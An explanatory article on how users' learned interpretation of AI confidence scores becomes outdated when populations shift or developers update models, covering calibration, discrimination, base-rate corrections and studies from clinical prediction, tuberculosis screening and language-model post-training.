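# Outdated User Calibration After AI Confidence Scores Change Meaning

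## What a confidence score means and how a user's reading of it goes out of date

Many AI systems give each answer a *confidence score*, a number (usually a percentage) that represents the probability that the answer is right. A medical aid may mark a scan as positive for a disease and print "80%" beside the result, and a language model may end an answer with "I am 80% sure". People who use such a system for weeks or months learn how much to trust its scores. If the system later begins to receive different cases, or its developer replaces the model, answers marked 80% may be right more or less often than before. The user's reading of the score is then out of date, even though the score looks the same.

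Research on the problem comes from medical statistics, machine learning and the psychology of advice, and these fields sometimes use different words for the same quantity.

### Calibration and discrimination

A system is *calibrated* if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives this standard definition. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, and it is separate from accuracy. A system that reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but still gets three answers in ten wrong.

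A language model's confidence can refer to the internal probabilities it assigns to the words it produces, a percentage it states in its answer, or whether it hedges or declines to answer. These signals can conflict. A user normally sees only the text, so for the user the score is whatever appears on the screen.

The table below gives invented figures for 1,000 positive calls by a scan-reading aid. The chance that a positive call is right is the chance that the disease is present, so medical research on risk prediction applies directly.

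| Reported confidence | Positive calls | Right calls | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 36 | 36% | 24 points |
| 70% | 200 | 94 | 47% | 23 points |
| 80% | 400 | 240 | 60% | 20 points |
| 90% | 300 | 231 | 77% | 13 points |

The usual summary of such a table is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each band weighted by its share of the answers:

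ECE = sum over bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in band − confidence in band|

For the aid in the table, this is 0.1 × 24 + 0.2 × 23 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 13 = 18.9 percentage points, or 0.189. A reliability diagram, which plots observed accuracy against reported confidence, would show all four points below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence.

The ECE alone would not show that direction. It uses absolute gaps, so overconfidence and underconfidence both increase it, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) note in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. The result also depends on where the analyst draws the bands. Reporting the system's overall accuracy on every answer is an easy way to make the ECE small. The aid in the table is right on 601 of 1,000 calls, so printing "60%" beside each of them would bring the ECE almost to zero, but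 the score would be useless for telling which calls are more likely to be right.

Such a score lacks *discrimination*, the degree to which confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the same case to distinguish discrimination from calibration. A constant score of 0.6 on answers that are right 60% of the time has perfect calibration and no discrimination. The common measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The scores in the table have an AUROC of 0.65, counting ties as half. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, language models answering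 realistic factual questions mostly had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the developer relabelled the four bands in the table as 36%, 47%, 60% and 77%, the ECE would fall to zero and the AUROC would stay at 0.65. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, using a model for ovarian tumours. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUROC would not change, but the model would now steer even a woman at extremely high risk away from advanced surgery.

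*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year heart risk that a validation study had run on two million patients. Their AUROCs, which measure discrimination, were nearly equal at 0.771 and 0.776, so a developer who checked only discrimination would have missed that the model with the slightly higher figure overestimated risk. At the customary treatment threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other would select 206.

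### What the user expects

Calibration compares the confidence a system reports with how often it is right at each confidence level. The *user mapping* is the accuracy that a user expects from the AI at each level. A user who takes the scan aid's scores at face value expects 80% of its "80%" calls to be right, while one who has kept count of how often those calls were right expects 60%.

Users mostly have to build this mapping from experience, because developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

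Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, give the mapping a mathematical form. They treat it as a straight line in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p):

log-odds of expected accuracy = b + w × log-odds of reported confidence

The intercept b is the user's baseline trust, and the slope w is the user's sensitivity to differences between scores. A user with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score literally. The 200 participants in their experiment started, on average, with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69, which corresponds to expecting 65% accuracy at a reported 50% and 83% at a reported 80%. New users therefore expected higher accuracy than low scores reported, and took high scores roughly at face value.

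The ECE formula gives the user's own calibration error when the accuracy the user expects replaces reported confidence. Li and Steyvers compute it this way, but they asked participants to judge on each trial whether the AI was right and used the share of "yes" answers as the expected accuracy. A person who correctly expects 80% accuracy and wants to score well should answer "yes" every time, so this measure can show an error where there is none. They relied on the fitted model for the curves themselves.

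A user can be well calibrated to a miscalibrated model. In one of Li and Steyvers's groups, the AI's scores were too high, so answers it gave with 75% confidence were right only about half the time. Participants got immediate feedback over 50 trials and learned to discount the scores. Their judgments of whether the AI was right went from 55% correct in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. The task made this easy, because right and wrong answers had such different scores that an ideal observer would have judged 97% of them correctly. Real systems' scores separate right from wrong answers far less well.

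Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be right, showing them the model's explanations but not its internal confidence. The internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the people's estimates did, with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78 against about 0.6. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. Because the participants never saw a confidence score, the study measures their general expectations and is only indirect evidence of how people read scores.

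A user can also fall into the reverse case when the developer repairs the scores. Suppose a user of the scan aid has memorized the table and reads "60%" as 36%. The developer then does a *recalibration*, which adjusts the reported scores to match observed accuracy again. A call marked 60% is now right 60% of the time, but the user, who hasn't heard about the change, still expects 36%. The user's error at that score has risen from zero to 24 points, even though the model's has fallen to zero.

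### How the mapping goes out of date

An *outdated mapping* is a user mapping that used to fit the AI but no longer does. Suppose that the table describes the scan aid today, and that a year ago every band matched, so calls marked 80% were right 80% of the time. The user correctly learned this through long use. Today those calls are right 60% of the time, but the user still reads the score as 80%. Working alone on the same cases, the user was right 70% of the time a year ago and still is, so following the "80%" calls used to improve the user's results and now worsens them.

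The aid's accuracy at a given score has changed, while the screen and the user have not. This can happen in two ways.

A confidence score can change meaning when the model receives different kinds of cases. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was built or tested on and those it now receives. It often involves the *base rate*, or how common an outcome is in a population. Van Calster and colleagues observed in 2019 that a model developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where it is rarer, and that patient populations in one place also change over time.

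A user's reading can also go out of date because the model changes. In a *silent update*, the developer alters the model, or the system around it, without telling users. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that an update can raise an AI's accuracy and still hurt the joint performance of person and machine, because the AI's behaviour no longer fits what the person has learned about when to believe it. Calibration can also get worse while accuracy improves, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report for the later stages of training that turn a raw language model into an assistant.

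From the user's chair the two routes may look the same, since in both the "80%" calls simply fail more often than they did. To recover, the user has to get through five steps:

1. Get *outcome feedback*, that is, learn afterwards whether the AI's answers were right.
2. Notice a pattern in the outcomes. A single wrong call is no evidence of change, because one "80%" call in five was wrong even when the score was accurate.
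3. Attribute the pattern to a change in what the score means, and not to bad luck or a run of hard cases.
4. Revise the mapping, preferably score by score. In the table the calls marked 90% are still right 77% of the time, which beats the user's own 70%, so a user who gave up on the aid altogether would lose something.
5. Act on the revised mapping when the next call comes.

People can fail at any of these steps, and the experiments give reason to consider them separately. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant that had been either always right or always wrong on the earlier ones. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant with the good record persuaded them on 67% of final questions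 and the one with the bad record on 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference.

Researchers cannot assume that users who received feedback changed their minds, either. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which participants saw whether an AI had been right and then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. Participants left their estimate unchanged in 67.3% of trials. Some may have rounded their answers or not bothered to enter small changes, and one more outcome is often weak evidence. The question also asked about the AI's correctness in general, not at each confidence level.

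### Trust and reliance

The last step, acting, requires distinguishing trust from reliance. *Trust* is an attitude towards a system, while *reliance* is the behaviour of acting on its answers. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, matches trust with questionnaires and reliance with observation of what people do. Studies that use trust as a stand-in for reliance, or the reverse, can reach badly wrong conclusions.

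In an experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, participants identified cities from photographs with the help of an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average reported confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Among participants who received no feedback, stated trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but the average rate at which they adopted the AI's advice rose with the AI's reported confidence, from 40% to 57% to 70%.

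People can also rely heavily on an AI they don't trust. In the first of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who had seen an assistant fail four times out of four later rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, yet 61% of them had accepted its answer to the fifth question, on which they had felt very unsure. In a later experiment, which used questions that participants had answered correctly and with high confidence, 21% accepted a consistently wrong assistant's answer, which was not reliably above chance. Distrust seems to protect people less when they have no firm answer of their own. In an interview study, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students also expressed doubts about AI's competence but relied on it heavily.

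A trust questionnaire cannot show whether people rely on an AI too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured reliance through behaviour. It defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Researchers can count these cases once the answers are known, but users have to decide beforehand, so for them it makes more sense to compare rates. In those terms, *over-reliance* is following the AI where one's own judgment would do better, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it where the AI would do better. By this standard, the user of the scan aid who keeps following every "80%" call is over-relying on it, even though six of every ten calls followed turn out to be right.

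## How new populations change what a score means

Nobody altered the scan-reading aid, but its "80%" calls went from 80% right to 60% right because its patients changed. A year ago, 40% of the people whose scans it read had the disease. Doctors now refer patients more readily, and only 20% have it.

Statisticians describe a population by how inputs and outcomes occur together. For the aid, the input x is the scan and the outcome y is whether the disease is present. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) distinguishes three basic kinds of distribution shift by what changes and what stays fixed. Real populations often undergo more than one kind at once.

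| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate shift (label shift, prior probability shift) | How common each outcome is, P(y) | What cases with each outcome look like, P(x given y) | Lost, by a calculable amount | Survives |
| Covariate shift | Which inputs arrive, P(x) | The chance of the outcome for each input, P(y given x) | Survives in an ideal model, often not in a real one | Can rise or fall |
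| Concept shift | The chance of the outcome for each input, P(y given x) | Which inputs arrive, P(x) | Usually lost | Depends on the change |

### Changed base rates

The effect of a base-rate shift follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds, p ÷ (1 − p):

odds of disease given the score = likelihood ratio of the score × prior odds of disease

The prior odds are the odds of disease before anyone looks at the scan. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often diseased people get that score than healthy people do. In a pure base-rate shift, diseased people's scans look the way they always did, and so do healthy people's. Each group therefore gets the same spread of scores as before, and the likelihood ratio stays the same. If the score was calibrated in the old population, dividing the new equation by the old one leaves

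true odds now = reported odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

The aid's prior odds were 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.667 in the old population and are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 in the new one, so the factor is 0.25 ÷ 0.667 = 0.375. A reported 80% for "present" corresponds to odds of 4. Multiplying by 0.375 gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%. The same factor turns 60%, 70% and 90% into 36%, 47% and 77%, the observed accuracies of the aid's other positive calls. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier for the old population needs this correction in the new one.

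The aid also gives negative answers, and 80% confidence in "absent" means a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 0.375 gives odds of 0.094, or about a 9% chance of disease, so "absent" is now right about 91% of the time. The displayed 80% is therefore 20 points too high for "present" and 11 points too low for "absent".

A developer who measures accuracy across "present" and "absent" answers together can miss this change. Suppose the aid used to give 500 answers of each kind at 80% confidence, with 400 right in each group. In a new population of the same size, half as many people are diseased and a third more are healthy. At that confidence, the aid now gives about 333 "present" answers, of which 200 (60%) are right, and about 583 "absent" answers, of which 533 (91%) are right. The combined accuracy is still 80%, or 733 right out of 917.

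A base-rate shift moves every score by the same constant in log-odds, here 0.98. Li and Steyvers represent the user's mapping as a straight line with slope w and intercept b. After the shift, w should stay at 1, but b should move to −0.98 for "present" and +0.98 for "absent", so a user who keeps a single mapping for "80% sure" cannot fit both. A developer who knows the new base rate can correct the scores by adding one constant. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes such an adjustment for a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, between two hospitals where the incidence was 2.4% and 9.7%.

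Discrimination stays the same because the formula raises or lowers all disease probabilities together without changing their order. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) gives both the general result and its implication that, if the AUROC has changed, the shift cannot have been only a change in base rate.

Hospitals with different base rates often have different kinds of patients too. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres. At specialist oncology centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. If only the base rate differed, a predicted risk of 80% that was calibrated at the specialist centres would mean a 56% risk at the others. But every model the study tested also had a lower AUROC outside the specialist centres (0.85 to 0.93,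 compared with 0.90 to 0.95), so the tumours probably differed as well, and 56% is only a first estimate.

The label shift assumption, that cases within each class look the same across populations, is most plausible when the outcome causes the input, as a disease causes the signs on a scan. In weather forecasting, the input causes the outcome, since today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's rain, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls label shift incoherent there.

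The odds formula works well for a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to rank more than five million patients by their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score with its original coefficients for each year from 2016 to 2020. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, but the share of patients who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, mostly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Among patients at or above the 90th percentile, whom the system counts as high-risk, that share fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Given only the change in base rate, the formula predicts a fall to 14.9%, so the base rate explains most of the fall.

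The study also found that the AUROC stayed stable while the predictions for the highest-risk patients lost their calibration. Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly, many of them related to telehealth and hospital visits, but removing the shifted inputs from the model did not reduce the drift. Clinicians could hardly have seen this in the score, because the system displays a percentile, and a tenth of patients rank in the top tenth however many fall ill.

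### Changed inputs

In a covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but each kind of case carries the same risk as before. A model that reported the exact probability for every input would stay calibrated in any mix. Real models are not that exact, so a covariate shift can still hurt them, as *Shift Happens* (2021) notes.

Calibration is an average over all the cases that share a score. Suppose an AI aid's "80%" calls are right 90% of the time for older patients and 70% of the time for younger ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 80% and the score looks perfectly calibrated. In a clinic where four in five of these patients are young, the same calls are right 74% of the time, even though the aid is as accurate as before within each age group.

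If all the cases that share a score are alike, changing the mix of cases doesn't change what the score means. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) gives an example with a single input, in which the model exaggerates the true log-odds fivefold. Its "80%" always means 57%, so a user who had learned this would still read the score correctly in any new population, even though the model is badly miscalibrated.

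A model discriminates less well when patients are more alike, because it gives them similar scores. Van Calster and colleagues also discuss a validation of 104 cardiovascular disease models, in which the median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in new data. The patients in the new data were more alike, which accounted for about a third of the drop.

When a language model answers questions with fixed right answers, a new set of questions changes only the inputs. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave six question sets to eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and asked for a probability with each answer. The models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy 79%, but the gap depended on the questions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, where accuracy was about 59%.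 On science questions and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest were underconfident. Someone who learned from the science questions that a model is right more often than its stated confidence suggests would wrongly expect the same on the logic problems.

One explanation, which Michael and colleagues take from research on human judgment, is that accuracy falls as questions get harder, but confidence falls less because it is only loosely tied to difficulty. To test the effect of difficulty alone, they asked the models to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, and to give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They took the true probabilities from official life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34%, while the true probability was about 10%.

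For every ten points of added difficulty, overconfidence grew by an average of 1.7 points in the five models sold as reasoning models, compared with 7.3 points in the other six. Those five models' average confidence on the task, 53.5%, was also close to their average score of 54.2%.

Newer models' confidence scores can still be far off on harder material. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, then attempted them. Its average forecast for the 87 that were clearly stated and still open was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%).

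| Forecast | Conjectures | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.71, so they were still useful for choosing which conjectures to attempt first. That estimate rests on only nine successes, though, and a list of problems chosen for their high forecasts will tend to overrepresent those whose forecasts are too high. The forecasts also came before any attempt, so they are not quite the same as confidence in a finished answer. Khaitan and colleagues did not run the same test on familiar mathematics, so it is unclear how much of the gap was due to the new material.

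### Inputs unlike the training data

A new population may include cases unlike any the model was trained on. A cautious person might be less sure about such a case, but a model's confidence score won't necessarily fall.

Training fits a model's scores only to the training cases, so its scores on other cases depend on how the fitted function happens to extend beyond them. Suppose a simple model, fitted to tumours of one to three centimetres, estimates the log-odds that a tumour is malignant as 2 × (size in centimetres − 2). It gives a three-centimetre tumour an 88% chance of being malignant and a six-centimetre tumour 99.97%, although no tumour in the training data was that large. A neural network is far more flexible, so many versions of it could give the same scores on all the training cases and very different scores elsewhere. Ordinary training doesn't favour the versions whose scores are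 less confident on unfamiliar cases. A classifier also divides its probability among a fixed list of answers, so if a scan shows a disease that is not on the list, the classifier still ranks a listed answer first, sometimes with a high score.

Developers often correct a model's scores after training. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy on a set of held-out cases. If those cases come from the old population, the correction cannot fix the scores for the new one. It uses only the raw scores, so an old-population case and a new-population case with the same raw scores get the same corrected score. If the model is right on 80% of such cases from the old population and 50% from the new one, a correction fitted to the old population will show 80% confidence for both.

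Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration degraded under shift even where models kept part of their accuracy, according to a summary in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026). Some later vision models did not follow this pattern. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, and on altered or newly collected versions of it. On a fresh set of photographs gathered by the original procedure, the older models' expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while the newer models' fell by 0.022 to 0.037.

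The newer models had been underconfident on the familiar photographs. The shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both generations, which made the older models more overconfident and the newer ones better calibrated. Anyone who had learned to allow for the newer models' underconfidence would still have had to relearn what their scores meant, as after a recalibration.

The same experiments show that a correction fitted to old data can worsen calibration on new data. On familiar photographs, temperature scaling cut the ECE of one newer model, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. On heavily corrupted photographs, it raised the ECE of another, EVA, by 0.018 to 0.034. This is probably because correcting underconfidence raises the scores, which removes the margin that had offset the shift. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues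 (2025) studied 420 models and eight tasks, which included mammograms, chest X-rays and wildlife photographs. Methods that improved calibration on shifted images often made it worse on familiar ones.

Broad pretraining seems to improve calibration. In Roschewitz and colleagues' tests, classifiers adapted from large general-purpose models were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. But Hekler and colleagues found that newer models' resilience on ImageNet did not carry over to photographs of skin lesions, where calibration error again rose as accuracy fell. They attribute the ImageNet results to pretraining on vast numbers of similar pictures, which few medical specialties can supply.

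The evidence on language models' internal signals is mixed too. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) reports that the relation between the probability a model assigns to a word and whether that word is correct looked fairly stable across settings, and that calibrating on general instructions worked almost as well as calibrating on the target task. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested small add-on models that estimate a language model's chance of success from its internal activity. These add-on models carried over reasonably well to new questions in the same field but not consistently to new fields, such as from factual knowledge to mathematics.

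### A changed relation between input and outcome

In a concept shift, the same input starts to carry a different risk. One example is EuroSCORE, which predicts the chance that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the average prediction was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, but the death rate had fallen to 2.8%.

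The average prediction rose while the death rate fell. A lower base rate alone would have lowered both, and riskier patients alone should have raised both, so the risk for patients with the same characteristics must have fallen. Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may have both lowered that risk and encouraged surgeons to accept frailer patients. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, presumably because better care helped patients without much changing how they ranked by risk.

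Using a prediction model can also cause such a change. If doctors respond to high scores with effective treatment, fewer high-scoring patients will come to harm, and the scores will begin to overestimate their risk.

A model loses discrimination when the relation it depends on disappears. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on patient characteristics and hospital routine, such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, the AUROC fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The network had apparently relied on the circumstances of the X-ray. At a hospital where those circumstances were unrelated to fractures, its scores would be of little use even for ranking patients.

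### Drift over time and between places

In real data, the kinds of shift usually occur together. The best-known example is kidney injury in hospital. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven kinds of statistical and machine-learning model on admissions to US veterans' hospitals. According to Van Calster and colleagues, the models were built on data from 2003 and tested on new patients up to 2012. Their AUROCs stayed near 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated the risk while the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

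A reported 20% would mean about 16.5% after that fall, according to the odds formula. Davis found that overestimation grew as event rates declined, which fits a base-rate shift. Davis also found that the models' calibration diverged when the relations between predictors and outcome changed. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than regression models, so scores from two tools that once agreed on the same patients could later need to be interpreted differently.

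A change of place can affect what a score means more than years of drift. In tests of one model of COVID-19 deaths in hospital on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, observed deaths averaged 65% of the predicted number. Based on the variation between groups, Van Calster and colleagues estimate that a new hospital should expect a figure between 23% and 189%. The same model might overestimate deaths fourfold in one hospital and underestimate them by almost half in another.

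*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tested a model of severe tooth loss that was fitted to 2016 data from a US health survey and then left unchanged. By 2024, the survey contained 21% fewer cases than the model predicted. A different national survey contained 35% more cases than predicted. The AUROC stayed between 0.85 and 0.87 throughout.

*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested three models that predict clicks on advertisements and found that, contrary to expectation, calibration error did not increase with the age of the training data. In one test, all three models predicted too few clicks on the first two days and too many on the fourth, so a user who corrected for the early error would have made the fourth day's error worse. A second test with a later starting date did not show this pattern.

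Some scores keep their meaning for years. The veterans' risk score showed no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues tested models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at two German hospitals over three or four years that included the pandemic. No model's AUROC changed significantly. The kidney-injury models also stayed calibrated, but calibration shifted for the sepsis and delirium models at one hospital and slightly for the sepsis model at the other. Several of the researchers worked for the company that developed the models.

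The researchers suspect that the shifts stem from how hospitals record outcomes. Laboratory values define kidney injury, whereas the sepsis and delirium labels came from billing-style discharge codes, and coding habits change. The researchers calculated that the shifts had not reduced the models' clinical usefulness. But at the first hospital, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the incidence of sepsis was 1.7% in both years. Since the model missed about the same proportion of sepsis cases as before, an alert was roughly 30% less likely to be right in 2021 than in 2018.

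## How model updates change what a score means

The scan-reading aid's scores changed meaning because its patients changed. A developer can also change what the scores mean by updating the system, even if the patients stay the same. Before displaying a score, a system may choose a model, add instructions to the request, run the model, compute a score and compare it with a display threshold. An update to any of these steps can change how often an answer marked "80%" is right.

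| Change | Accuracy | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | Moves, in different directions for different cases | Usually moves |
| Post-training of a language model | Usually rises | Usually rises by more |
| Compression | Usually falls a little | Often stays about the same |
| New prompt | May move | Usually moves |
| New score formula | Usually stays the same | Moves |
| Moved display threshold | Stays the same | Stays the same, but a label such as "high confidence" covers different answers |
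| Routing to another model | Moves for the routed requests | Moves for the routed requests |

Calibration survives only if accuracy and confidence move together:

change in average overconfidence = change in average confidence − change in accuracy

If an update raises accuracy by four points and average confidence by ten, the answers become six points more overconfident on average.

### A more accurate model with a less reliable score

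An average can hide larger changes at particular scores. In the invented figures below, two versions of an AI aid answer the same 1,000 questions.

| Reported confidence | Old version: answers | Old version: right | New version: answers | New version: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 180 (60%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| 80% | 400 | 320 (80%) | 300 | 255 (85%) |
| 90% | 300 | 270 (90%) | 600 | 492 (82%) |
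| All answers | 1,000 | 770 (77%) | 1,000 | 817 (81.7%) |

The new version is right more often, and its average confidence of 84% is only 2.3 points above its accuracy. But it gives 90% confidence to many harder questions that the old version scored lower, so its answers marked 90% are right only 82% of the time.

Suppose a user accepts every "90%" answer unchecked and catches all the errors among the rest. The user misses 30 wrong answers with the old version and 108 with the new one. The update may still feel like an improvement, because the user has 400 answers to check instead of 700.

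### Retraining

Retraining means fitting a model again, usually on newer or larger data, and it rarely improves the model on every input. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) compared six commercial services, three image taggers and three language models, before and after an update. OpenAI's GPT-3 improved by an average of 0.038 on F1, which here measures how well an answer's words match a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. It did better on 21.2% of questions and worse on 14%.

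Google's image service became slightly more accurate overall between 2020 and 2022, but its accuracy at tagging people in black-and-white photographs fell by 17.7 percentage points. Across the six services, the researchers found that updates had made results significantly worse for 63 groups of similar cases. Users got little warning; in the release note for its image service, for example, Microsoft mentioned only "general performance and AI quality improvements".

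Eyuboglu and colleagues compared answers rather than confidence scores, so they did not measure calibration. Still, an archivist who knew how often Google's "people" tag was right would have had to relearn that rate for old photographs, unless the service's confidence in those tags had fallen about as much as their accuracy.

Retraining can also change the scale of the scores while discrimination stays almost the same. In *CAD4TB software updates*, Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) ran 9,912 chest X-rays from rural South Africa through three successive versions of a program that looks for signs of tuberculosis. The program scores each X-ray from 0 to 100. The score is not a probability, but health workers use it in a similar way, choosing a threshold above which a person gets a sputum test.

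| | Version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Median score | 28 | 35 | 11 |
| People sent for a sputum test at a threshold of 40 | 27.0% | 45.9% | 10.3% |
| Confirmed cases missed at a threshold of 40 | 20.2% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Threshold that best matched a radiologist's sensitivity | 40 | 47 | 20 |

A clinic that kept its threshold at 40 when it moved from version 6 to version 7 would have missed three times as many cases. The share of people scoring above 40 who had tuberculosis also changed. Among people with sputum results, the published figures imply that it was about 3.7% under version 5, 2.6% under version 6 and 8.1% under version 7. These estimates rest on only 99 confirmed cases.

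Clinics could tell from the version number that something had changed, but the manufacturer did not explain what. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, a later study in South Africa and Lesotho, also found that versions 6 and 7 needed different thresholds.

A competing program, qXR, had a more stable scale. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* reports that its AUROC rose from 0.872 to 0.906 between versions 2 and 3, while the share of cases it caught at a given threshold stayed similar. The higher AUROC presumably means that fewer healthy people scored above the threshold. A high score would then have become somewhat more trustworthy, and a user who still interpreted scores the old way would have trusted it too little.

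### Post-training of language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, which produces a *base model*. They then turn it into an assistant by post-training it on example conversations and with rewards for good answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as the historical case of the loss of calibration that can come with post-training.

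Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation. Next-word training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. Take a question with two possible answers, and a model that gives its favourite 70% when such favourites are right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is

−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696

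If it gave them 60%, the penalty would be 0.673. Training therefore pushes the model towards the calibrated figure, as long as the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. Post-training is often aimed at other goals, such as producing answers that people prefer, and those goals don't guarantee the same push.

Nakkiran and colleagues asked a model each question many times, grouped the answers by meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, but post-trained models were not. Calibration was also unreliable in base models that reasoned step by step, which makes the final answer harder to predict. Turning on step-by-step reasoning could therefore change what a score means even without new training.

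The rewards may also encourage overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most tests give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

For a direct before-and-after comparison, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six openly available models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They ran each base model and its post-trained version, the latter both with and without the chat format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. These are the averages over the six models:

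| Version | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.393 |
| Post-trained, without chat format | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.548 |
| Post-trained, with chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.608 |

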